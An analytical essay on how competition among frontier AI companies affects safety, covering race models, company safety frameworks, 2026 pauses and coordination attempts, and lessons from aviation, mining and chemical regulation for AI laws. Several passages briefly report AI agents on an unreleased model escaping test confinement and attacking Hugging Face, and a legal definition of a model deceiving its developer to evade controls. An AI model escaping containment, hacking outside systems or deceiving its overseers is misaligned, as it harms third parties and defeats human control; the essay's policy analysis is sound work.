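Frontier AI companies compete as hard as any power producer, but most of their safety rules are promises they wrote themselves and can change. A decade before the companies made these promises, researchers were asking how an AI race would affect safety.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. The losing teams' precautions don't affect that chance.

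How hard the teams race depends on their "enmity", or how much they mind losing to one another. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two companies, A and B, have enmity 1. Neither knows its own capability or the other's, and each capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, and A considers cutting its own to 0.79.

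- A's chance of winning would rise by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to A, so it gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008.
- A would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now be 0.01 riskier, so it loses 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

A comes out ahead, so it makes the cut, and B does the same. They keep going until both reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%. In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability, the teams settle at:

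safety = range of capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

up to a maximum of 1. Five companies would settle at 0.2, with an 80% chance of disaster. If the two companies' enmity fell to 0.5, they would both return to full safety.

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous. Suppose both companies learn that A's capability is 0.7 and B's is 0.6. B can drop all its precautions and score 0.6, so A can raise its safety level to only 0.1 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster is 90%. With a bigger lead, A could be more careful. Averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when the companies didn't know the capabilities.

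### Where the industry differs from the model

Some of this resembles the AI industry in 2026. A few companies lead, they care a lot about who wins, and anyone can compare their models within days of release.

A company that comes second in the AI race can still sell its model and try again. Its precautions also matter, because even an unreleased model can cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped their confinement during testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts more than 17,000 separate actions by the agents over a weekend.

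*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose how much computing power to use to make AI more capable. It drops the assumption that only the winner's safety counts, so a catastrophe at any of the companies ruins all three. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

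| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% each | 75% |
| One company slows down alone | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% each | 6% |

The 75% is an input that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, so the table can't show how dangerous competition really is. With a starting risk of 25%, competition for the prize explains, on average, less than half of the gap between racing and a common rule.

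The model is more useful for showing how companies might respond to one another. Contrary to a common fear, rivals slow down somewhat when one company does, but the industry gets only 27% of the benefit of a common rule. Better safety research also helps less than expected. If it became 25% more productive, the risk at the old pace would fall from 75% to 63%, but the companies would speed up, much as Rasmussen's drivers did with better brakes, and the actual risk would be 66%.

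In other models, openness helps companies slow down. In Gan's model, companies slow to the coordinated pace if each publishes every advance immediately, because nobody can get ahead. Real companies would publish late or hold something back, and the model leaves out criminals who might use what they publish. Gan also describes work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which a high risk of disaster stops two companies from racing forever, while hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy helped, but the teams in their model had no way to make an agreement and check that it was kept.

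The effect of competition on safety also depends on who would be harmed. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a risk that falls on the developer who cuts corners, which gives developers a selfish reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that harms everyone. Rivals in that model race however large the catastrophe is, because waiting doesn't protect a company from a disaster that a rival causes.

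People in a race may react to being behind rather than calculate the risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could develop quickly at some risk to themselves or more slowly and safely, with the maximum risk set at three different levels. Their unsafe choices depended more on how the race was going, mainly on whether they were behind, than on the size of the risk or their general attitude to risk. A game is weak evidence of how company leaders would behave, but the result suggests watching the company in second or third place most closely.

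### What the companies wrote about their rivals

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google in May 2024. Later versions contain clauses about what the company may do if its rivals are less careful.

| Framework | What the company might do | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Consider "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency | A reckless actor, such as a rogue state, might be about to cause a global catastrophe |
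| Anthropic, October 2024 | It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Its own model would then add little to the risk |
| Google, February 2025 | Its use of the safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Some safeguards do little good unless everyone adopts them |
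| OpenAI, April 2025 | It "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The rival would already have raised the risk, so OpenAI's safeguards could prevent less of it |

The argument for these clauses is reasonable. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's unguarded model, refusing to provide it prevents little harm and makes the careful company lose customers. OpenAI also set conditions for such a change: it would announce the change, check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

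The last condition still allows a large drop in safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards are at 10 on some scale and a careless rival's are at 4, OpenAI could go down to 5 and still keep its promise. A third company with a similar clause could do the same, so the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. Each company also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable.

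Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its promise to hold back more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards for them. The revision separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved much of the old promise into the second category. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

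Anthropic's revision is the clearest case of a company blaming competition for a weaker commitment, but competition was only one of its stated reasons. The company often couldn't tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, the government had become less interested in regulation, and some of the planned security measures looked too hard for one company to achieve. The new version also added regular public reports on risk.

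Some revisions are hard to explain by competition. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracked and said it would handle the problem through other policies. That September, Google added a danger threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. The two companies were competing with each other but moved in opposite directions on a similar danger, probably because they disagreed about how serious it was or how best to control it.

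### Shorter tests and departing staff

OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to assess OpenAI's newest models. The report relied largely on unnamed sources, and OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. METR, an outside evaluator, said publicly that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time.

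The drop in testing time from months to days may matter less than it appears to, because the six months for GPT-4 included work to improve the model as well as tests, and OpenAI had since learned a good deal about what to look for. But some dangers take time to find, however good the tools are, and a company in a hurry can also leave an outside evaluator with too little time.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. Whatever tests Google had run, outside users had no safety report to read during those weeks.

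Many safety researchers have left the leading companies, and some blamed commercial pressure. Jan Leike complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products" at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo left after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and William Saunders, another former employee, testified to the Senate in 2024. They saw decisions that outsiders did not. But unhappy employees have more reason to speak publicly than contented ones, and a resignation doesn't show whether the problem was caused by a rival's release, a bad manager or an honest disagreement about risk.

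*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a more serious allegation. During OpenAI's annual developer event on September 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, someone inside the company noticed the danger in time but lacked the authority to act on it. The executives may have wanted to keep up with rivals, or they may have thought the warnings were wrong.

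### Restraint under competition

Companies have slowed down for safety despite competition. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18, 2026, that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Two days later, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company was also slowing the release of new models. OpenAI's leaders later wrote that a pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

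OpenAI had other reasons to pause. The Hugging Face attack had embarrassed it, it faced a lawsuit from Florida, and it was short of computing power. In September it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan because its GPT-6 Astra model was using so much computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company short of chips gives up less by halting a training run. Not For Private Gain also questions how quickly OpenAI resumed training and testing the same models after only partly fixing the problem.

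In July 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download, saying it needed to run more safety tests. OpenAI could not have recalled the model after release, so it had an unusually strong reason to wait. Anthropic sells one model in two versions, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic gives up some sales but can still sell the same underlying model to most customers.

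Rivals have copied good practices as well as bad ones. Wccftech's *Sovereign AI Plays Officially Arrive* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic's 2024 testing agreements with the American government were the first of their kind. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that those three companies have since agreed to give the government early versions of their models before release. The government was asking every company for much the same thing, so none gave up much of an advantage by agreeing.

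### Trying to slow down together

Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September 2026 that the company might coordinate a pause with its rivals, Siddiqui reports. That month Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) summed up OpenAI's position in the title *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI had earlier called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

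The American government preferred voluntary arrangements. In August it met the leading companies and produced a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but it kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start".

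The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan thinks it would not slow the race. More safety work could still reduce the risk. In the model, raising every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though the companies race faster. Under a common rule, the same effort would cut that chance to 4%.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who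 would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about each next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

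Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. A company at the limit could use that method to make its model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text. The reply was useful because it showed two rivals discussing a limit in enough detail to find a flaw.

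Such talks carry a legal risk. If rivals agree to delay better products, customers may get less for their money, and antitrust law exists largely to prevent such harm. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

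Gan notes that American guidance already lets courts weigh the benefits of some joint ventures and industry standards against the harm to competition. An agreement on tests is probably easier to defend than an agreement on release dates, although release dates drive the race. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A legal limit would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would not need an agreement.

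The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an international declaration, sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. They promised outside tests "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

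Money became tighter during these talks. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December 2026 that the PHLX index of chip companies' shares had lost a quarter of its value in October and November. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to Basu, and Altman had postponed its public share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic was preparing its own public share sale with a prospectus that warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

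Falling share prices may lead a company to hurry a release to impress investors, as the airlines Madsen studied seemed to take more risks when they were close to a profit goal. But if investors give every company less money, the companies may all have to train more slowly, and none would lose ground to the others. It is too early to tell which effect on safety is larger.

### Whether danger has come to seem normal

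*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are drifting toward disaster without deciding to. "Normalization of deviance" comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch. It describes what happens when people break a safety norm without bad results, and after enough repetitions stop seeing the practice as a violation. The paper names four causes of this drift: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, information that doesn't reach the people in charge, and overseers who lose their independence.

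Of their cases, the Boeing 737 MAX shows the effects of competition most clearly. After Airbus announced a more efficient aircraft, Boeing put larger engines on its old 737 because designing a new plane would have taken longer. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software to correct it. Over time, Boeing gave the software more power to push the nose down and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the FAA, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers. Faulty sensor data contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

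Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three cases can't show how often such drift ends in disaster, because all three did. The Berkeley group's sample had the opposite bias, since it contained only organizations that looked reliable. Other aircraft makers have hurried to match a rival without such crashes.

The evidence about AI companies is thin. Barkett and colleagues claim that people arguing for caution now have to overcome those arguing for speed, as happened at NASA. Of the four works they cite for this, three date from 2018 or earlier, before any of today's frontier companies had a safety framework, and one is the race model. These works give reasons why the burden of proof might shift, but they aren't evidence that it has. The July attack is better evidence that something went wrong, though a company could also cause such an accident by misjudging a new danger once.

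Barkett and colleagues concede that the departures and revised frameworks could also mean that companies were "learning and adapting under difficult conditions". They also concede that AI companies know more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. So their paper is more useful as a warning about what could go wrong at these companies than as a diagnosis of what already has.

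### How to tell competition from learning

If AI companies are learning, their safety frameworks should change after new information about safety. If competition is weakening the frameworks, the rules should loosen after rivals' successes, and the clauses about rivals should become more firmly established. Those clauses spread and broadened between 2023 and 2026, which favors the competition explanation.

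Timing alone is weak evidence, because rivals release models so often. Suppose they make 12 major releases a year at random times. The chance that at least one falls in the two weeks before a particular revision is:

1 − e^(−12 × 14 ÷ 365) = 37%

Most companies have made only a few major revisions to their safety commitments, and even three revisions in a row would all follow a rival's release by chance about 5% of the time.

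Internal records would be much better evidence. They could show, for example, that executives relaxed a threshold because a rival was about to launch, even though the company's safety staff still believed the threshold was right and had no new test results. The subscribers' antitrust suit might make such records public, since its claim depends on what the companies said to one another about slowing down.

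Outsiders could also watch how a company reacts if a law ever binds all the main rivals to the same rule. A company that weakened a promise because of competition should be willing to restore it, since doing so would no longer put it behind. A company that weakened the promise because it had come to think the danger was smaller would probably oppose the stricter rule even if its rivals had to follow it too.

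## Whether mandated safety management changes behaviour or only paperwork

A law that bound all the main AI companies would keep careless ones from gaining an advantage over careful ones, but it would improve safety only if it changed how people work. Regulators of aviation, mining and chemicals have for years required companies to manage their own hazards. The results have been mixed, and a company can comply with such a requirement by producing documents that nobody reads.

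### What the American aviation rule requires

A safety management system is a company's documented process for finding hazards, assigning responsibility, checking controls and correcting faults. The FAA began requiring airlines to have one in 2015. In 2024 it extended the rule, Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, to charter and commuter operators, air-tour companies and aircraft makers. eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* contains the rule's text as of August 2026.

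An airline that wants to start flying to a mountain airport, for example, would go through these steps:

1. It describes the operation, including the airport, the aircraft, the crews and their procedures.
2. It looks for hazards, such as sudden downdrafts near the runway.
3. It judges how severe and how likely the harm from each hazard would be, and whether that risk is acceptable.
4. If the risk is too high, it designs a control, such as extra simulator training, and works out whether the control will be enough before introducing it.
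5. Once flights begin, it collects data, audits its own work, investigates incidents and reads confidential reports from staff. If pilots still struggle with the downdrafts, it goes back to the second step.

The rule requires one "accountable executive" to sign the safety policy. This executive must have final authority over operations and control the money and staff, so they can't blame a shortage on another department. Managers are responsible for finding hazards in their own areas, and the company must say which levels of management may accept a risk. The policy must include a clear statement about resources, but the rule sets no minimum for staff or spending, so it does not guarantee slack.

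Most of the audits are internal. An airline keeps the results for at least five years and must give the FAA, on request, whatever it needs to confirm that the safety management system exists. The FAA supervises aircraft makers more closely. It must approve their plans for setting up the system, and some makers must send it a summary of their employees' confidential reports every six months. Existing aircraft makers and charter operators have until May 28, 2027, to have their systems running, and charter operators must also declare that they comply.

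Part 5 sets no penalties of its own, so the FAA relies on its general powers to fine a company or to suspend or revoke its certificate. Losing the certificate is a severe threat because an airline can't fly without one, but the company decides for itself what counts as an acceptable risk. It is much easier for an inspector to show that a required document is missing than to show that a company with all its documents in order has accepted too much risk.

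### Planning laws and toxic chemicals

The best statistical evidence that mandatory planning can work comes from American factories. In the 1990s, 14 states began requiring plants that handled toxic chemicals to review their production and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The laws did not prescribe methods or results. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants across the country to compare changes at plants that had to plan with changes at plants that did not.

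Plants under the planning laws cut their total releases of toxic chemicals by more than plants not subject to them. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by changing a process so that it produced less waste, which suggests that some plants changed how they worked. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which used differences in when states adopted their programs, also found strong evidence that such programs can affect toxic releases.

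The plants reported their own releases, and states that passed these laws may have been pressing companies in other ways too. Planning laws also suit pollution unusually well. Factories release it every day, so managers can see whether a change has worked, and cutting releases often saves chemicals the company paid for. A plan to prevent a rare disaster offers neither the regular feedback nor the savings.

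There is little evidence of this quality for dangerous industries. According to the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, claims about the merits of different kinds of rule are too often anecdotal, and regulators should choose a kind they have the capacity to enforce.

### Good and bad mines in the same company

Mining companies use similar systems to protect workers, but the results can differ greatly between sites. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, studied 13 Australian mines belonging to two companies. They interviewed 151 people at the mines and 12 in corporate management, and ranked the mines by five years of injury statistics and audit scores.

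The first company, which they call Minerals Inc, imposed the same safety standards and audits on all its mines. Its overall record improved and some of its mines won safety awards, yet its best mine performed about twice as well as its worst. The second, Coal Company, had let each mine manage safety in its own way, and the gap between its best and worst mines was about the same.

Mistrust between workers and managers did the most damage. Miners at the worst sites did not report incidents because they feared they would "get nailed for something", and some thought the procedures existed to protect managers. At many mines, workers remembered an old grievance, such as an attempt to cut jobs, and judged every later safety campaign by it.

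The system also depended on deputies, the lowest level of management, who worked underground with each crew. They had been promoted from the crews and didn't want to lose their friends. Some had stopped a job for safety reasons, received a humiliating reprimand from a supervisor, and learned to do the minimum. Some middle managers let overdue safety repairs pile up because they regarded the system as paper shuffling.

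At one Coal Company mine, workers had to fill in a safety card at the start of each shift and before each new job, but managers gave them no time to do it. If a card takes five minutes and each miner starts six jobs in a shift, a crew of twelve needs a combined six hours per shift for the cards. Managers who require the cards without lowering the production target are in effect asking the crew to invent the answers.

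New government regulations and prosecutions of individual managers helped push Coal Company's head office to adopt company-wide standards it had never wanted. But mine managers doubted that their superiors were sincere, and one corporate leader admitted losing interest when reading about safety systems.

These findings don't prove that mistrust causes injuries, since a bad accident can also destroy trust. Gunningham and Sinclair chose the mines partly to include good and bad ones, so the gap between typical mines may be smaller. But mistrustful miners who hide minor injuries make their mine look safer than it is, so the real gap could be wider. Gunningham and Sinclair's later paper, *A Cluster of Mistrust*, examined the same problem at ten coal mines across three companies and again linked mistrust with poor safety.

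### Threat, obstacle or ally

*Governing Inside the Organization* (Gray and Silbey, 2014) explains why one rule can produce different behavior even within a single workplace. It draws on three projects: Gray's five months working in a Canadian steel factory, his interviews with 158 truck drivers at American truck stops, and a six-year study of safety in university laboratories by Silbey's team. Gray and Silbey found that people's view of the regulator depended largely on their expertise, their freedom to make decisions, and how often they dealt with regulators.

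| View of the regulator | Who tended to hold it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Factory workers, laboratory technicians | Made the workplace look safe during visits |
| Obstacle | Senior scientists | Left the rules to junior staff, or ignored them |
| Ally | Safety officers who dealt with regulators often | Worked with them to find ways to comply |

A few weeks into the factory job, Gray arrived to find visitors touring the plant, the floors clean, the guards back on the machines and everyone in protective equipment. The next day the guards were off again. A worker had signed forms for safety training they never received, afraid that 450 people would otherwise lose their jobs.

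Truck drivers saw regulators as a threat and an obstacle. Many falsified their logbooks because the legal 14-hour working window kept running while they sat in traffic or waited for a customer to unload. One driver who obeyed the limit had to park overnight near the Philadelphia docks, where he heard gunshots and got no rest, though the rule was meant to ensure rest. Because drivers hid such problems, regulators did not learn that the rule needed changing.

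The scientists are the closest match for AI researchers. They had a lot of freedom, rarely met a regulator, and thought nobody else could understand the hazards of substances they had just created. When a famous professor's laboratory failed an inspection, university staff often fixed the problem themselves instead of making the professor do it. An AI company might treat a star researcher the same way.

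Gray and Silbey didn't choose a representative sample, and they present the link between these attitudes and actual compliance as a hypothesis. But the hypothesis fits the evidence from the mines. It also fits Diablo Canyon, where managers dealt with the resident inspectors constantly and brought them problems.

### When a mandate changes more than documents

Almond and Gray (2017) point out in *Frontline safety* that most compliance happens when no regulator is present. A mandate therefore depends on what staff do after the inspector leaves. It seems most likely to change their habits when reporting a hazard leads to a repair instead of a reprimand, when managers allow time for the work, and when inspectors talk to the people who do it. Without those conditions, a company will probably produce the documents and little else. The publisher's summary of *Managing Mining Hazards* similarly concludes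 that formal systems are fully effective only when backed by trust and commitment.

This partly supports the view that culture comes first, but managers and regulators can create some of these conditions. A regulator can interview night-shift workers, protect people who report, and punish a company more for hiding a fault than for having one. It can also ask which decisions the documents have changed. If a company has written fifty risk assessments and none has delayed or altered anything, the assessments are probably only paperwork.

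*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of several years of research, warns that AI rules could produce the same "symbolic compliance". It notes that courts sometimes accept a company's procedures as evidence of care even when its practices haven't changed, so lawyers have a reason to want documented procedures whether or not they work. But many of the studies it covers suggest that the expectation of regulation is enough to change companies' behavior.

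### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers came under Part 5 because of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people within five months. In both crashes, faulty sensor data led the plane's new software to push the nose down.

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it delegates some of its authority to the manufacturer's own staff. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it. The unit's authorized representatives were supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing chose them, paid them and controlled their careers. Barkett and colleagues argue that after decades of successful cooperation, the FAA had come to trust Boeing instead of verifying its work.

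Some of the authorized representatives knew about a 2012 simulator test but did not tell the FAA, according to a 2020 report by the House Transportation Committee. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed that airline pilots would respond within four seconds.

Boeing later changed the software so that it could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn did not know about this change when it agreed to leave the software out of pilot manuals. Boeing wanted to spare its customers the cost of simulator training, which gave it a reason to make the software seem minor.

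The NRC's inspectors at Diablo Canyon were also heavily outnumbered, so a shortage of officials doesn't fully explain the failure. Those inspectors worked only for the NRC, while Boeing's representatives had to report bad news about their own employer, and their managers could make that unpleasant for them.

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed the software so that it compares two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf, banned companies from interfering with them, and told the FAA to require aircraft makers to have safety management systems.

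Boeing had already begun setting up a safety management system voluntarily. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. The next month, a group of experts that Congress had asked for reported on Boeing's safety culture. It found that the company's procedures followed international and FAA standards but did not ensure that employees understood their part in the system. Senior managers and other staff also saw the safety culture very differently, much as at the Australian mines.

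The system was still new, and the accident doesn't show that it was useless, but its correct procedures had not yet changed enough of what happened on the factory floor. The FAA responded by capping MAX production at 38 a month, and did not raise the cap until October 2025. A limit on output gives managers an incentive, which no manual can provide, to fix quality problems.

Barkett and colleagues compare Boeing's self-certification with the way AI companies define, run and enforce their own safety tests. AI companies have even more freedom in one respect, because a safety researcher who approves a new AI model usually answers only to the company, whereas Boeing's representatives had a legal duty to the FAA.

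### What AI laws require

The laws on frontier AI rely mostly on management-based rules. Coglianese and Crum, who recommend this approach, compare such rules to a leash, which protects other people only while someone holds it firmly.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, follow it, and report to the European Commission on each model. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Meta refused but must still comply with the Act.

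California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California requires these companies to publish a framework and makes it an offense to break it. New York amended its law to follow California's closely, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the state's financial regulator.

In Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would each create a regulator that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. A dash in the table marks a duty that Transformer's December 2026 summary of the three proposals does not mention.

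| Rule | Write a framework | Follow it | Admit inspectors | Report incidents | Stop | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, if the company signs the code | Yes, if it signs | The Commission can demand documents and access to a model | Yes | The Commission can restrict or recall a model | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
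| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | Usually within 15 days | No | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | No, but a state office will monitor companies | Within 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | — | No binding federal standards | Government evaluations | — | Regulator could block a model | None in force | Not law |
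| MONITOR Act | — | — | Government evaluations | — | No release of an advanced model without approval | None in force | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | — | — | Government evaluators inside companies | — | Regulator could block a model or limit the pace of progress | None in force, but developers would be liable for some harm to others | Discussion draft, with most measures 18 months after passage |

Europe's penalties are far larger than California's. A company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. If releasing a model a month early were worth $200 million to it, a single Californian penalty of $1 million would not deter it, even if the state were certain to find out. The largest European fine would be $900 million, which would deter the company if the chance of paying it were above 22% (200 ÷ 900). California could punish several violations at once, and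 bad publicity might hurt more than the fine, but California's law is weak against a company that cares only about money.

### Enforcement so far

Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have fined a frontier AI company under these rules by early December 2026. The Commission had been able to issue fines for only four months, and New York's law had not yet taken effect.

An early dispute in California shows how hard it can be to enforce a rule that a company wrote for itself. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its own framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. Under Braithwaite's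 enforced self-regulation, a regulator could have settled what the rule meant before approving it.

California's definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures someone. Otherwise, the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no reported injuries, so it may not have qualified, although it is the kind of near miss a regulator should study. The European code is broader and covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt.

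### How close each comes to enforced self-regulation

California has only the last step of Braithwaite's scheme, the power to punish a company for breaking its own framework. No official approves the framework, checks on the staff who apply it or can halt a release. A company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law mainly helps people who monitor the companies, by giving them published promises, protection for some whistleblowers and an attorney general to complain to. New York's new office may monitor companies with more expertise, but it will not be much like a resident inspector.

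Among the laws in force, the EU's AI Act comes closest. The Commission can examine a model, order changes and remove it from the European market, so it has a credible final threat. But it does not have to approve a framework in advance, and the Act's duties apply to models that companies put on the European market. A model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory may fall outside them, and the July attack came from an unreleased model.

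The MONITOR Act would add the approval step that the other laws lack, but for models rather than the company's rules, which is closer to licensing than to self-regulation. The FRONTIER Act would let a regulator block models but give it no binding standards to apply. Companies might then have to guess what the regulator wanted, as they already do with the Trump administration's unspecified criteria.

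The SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside the companies, where they could hear about problems that never reach a published report. The evaluators would have to work only for the government, or they could end up in the same position as Boeing's representatives. The Act's limits on the pace of progress would also give companies some protection from competition, which no law in force attempts to do, though not from rivals that the United States can't regulate.

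Any bill that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that no one has introduced yet. The Democrats who take control in January may be more willing to pass such laws, but President Trump could veto them.

None of the AI laws in force does much to preserve slack. An AI company could cut its testing staff by half without telling a regulator, unless its safety framework committed it to a staffing level. A rule like Britain's nuclear license condition would make the company analyze the effect of such a cut first, and one like the FAA's Part 5 would at least make it name one executive who controlled the budget and had to answer for the result.
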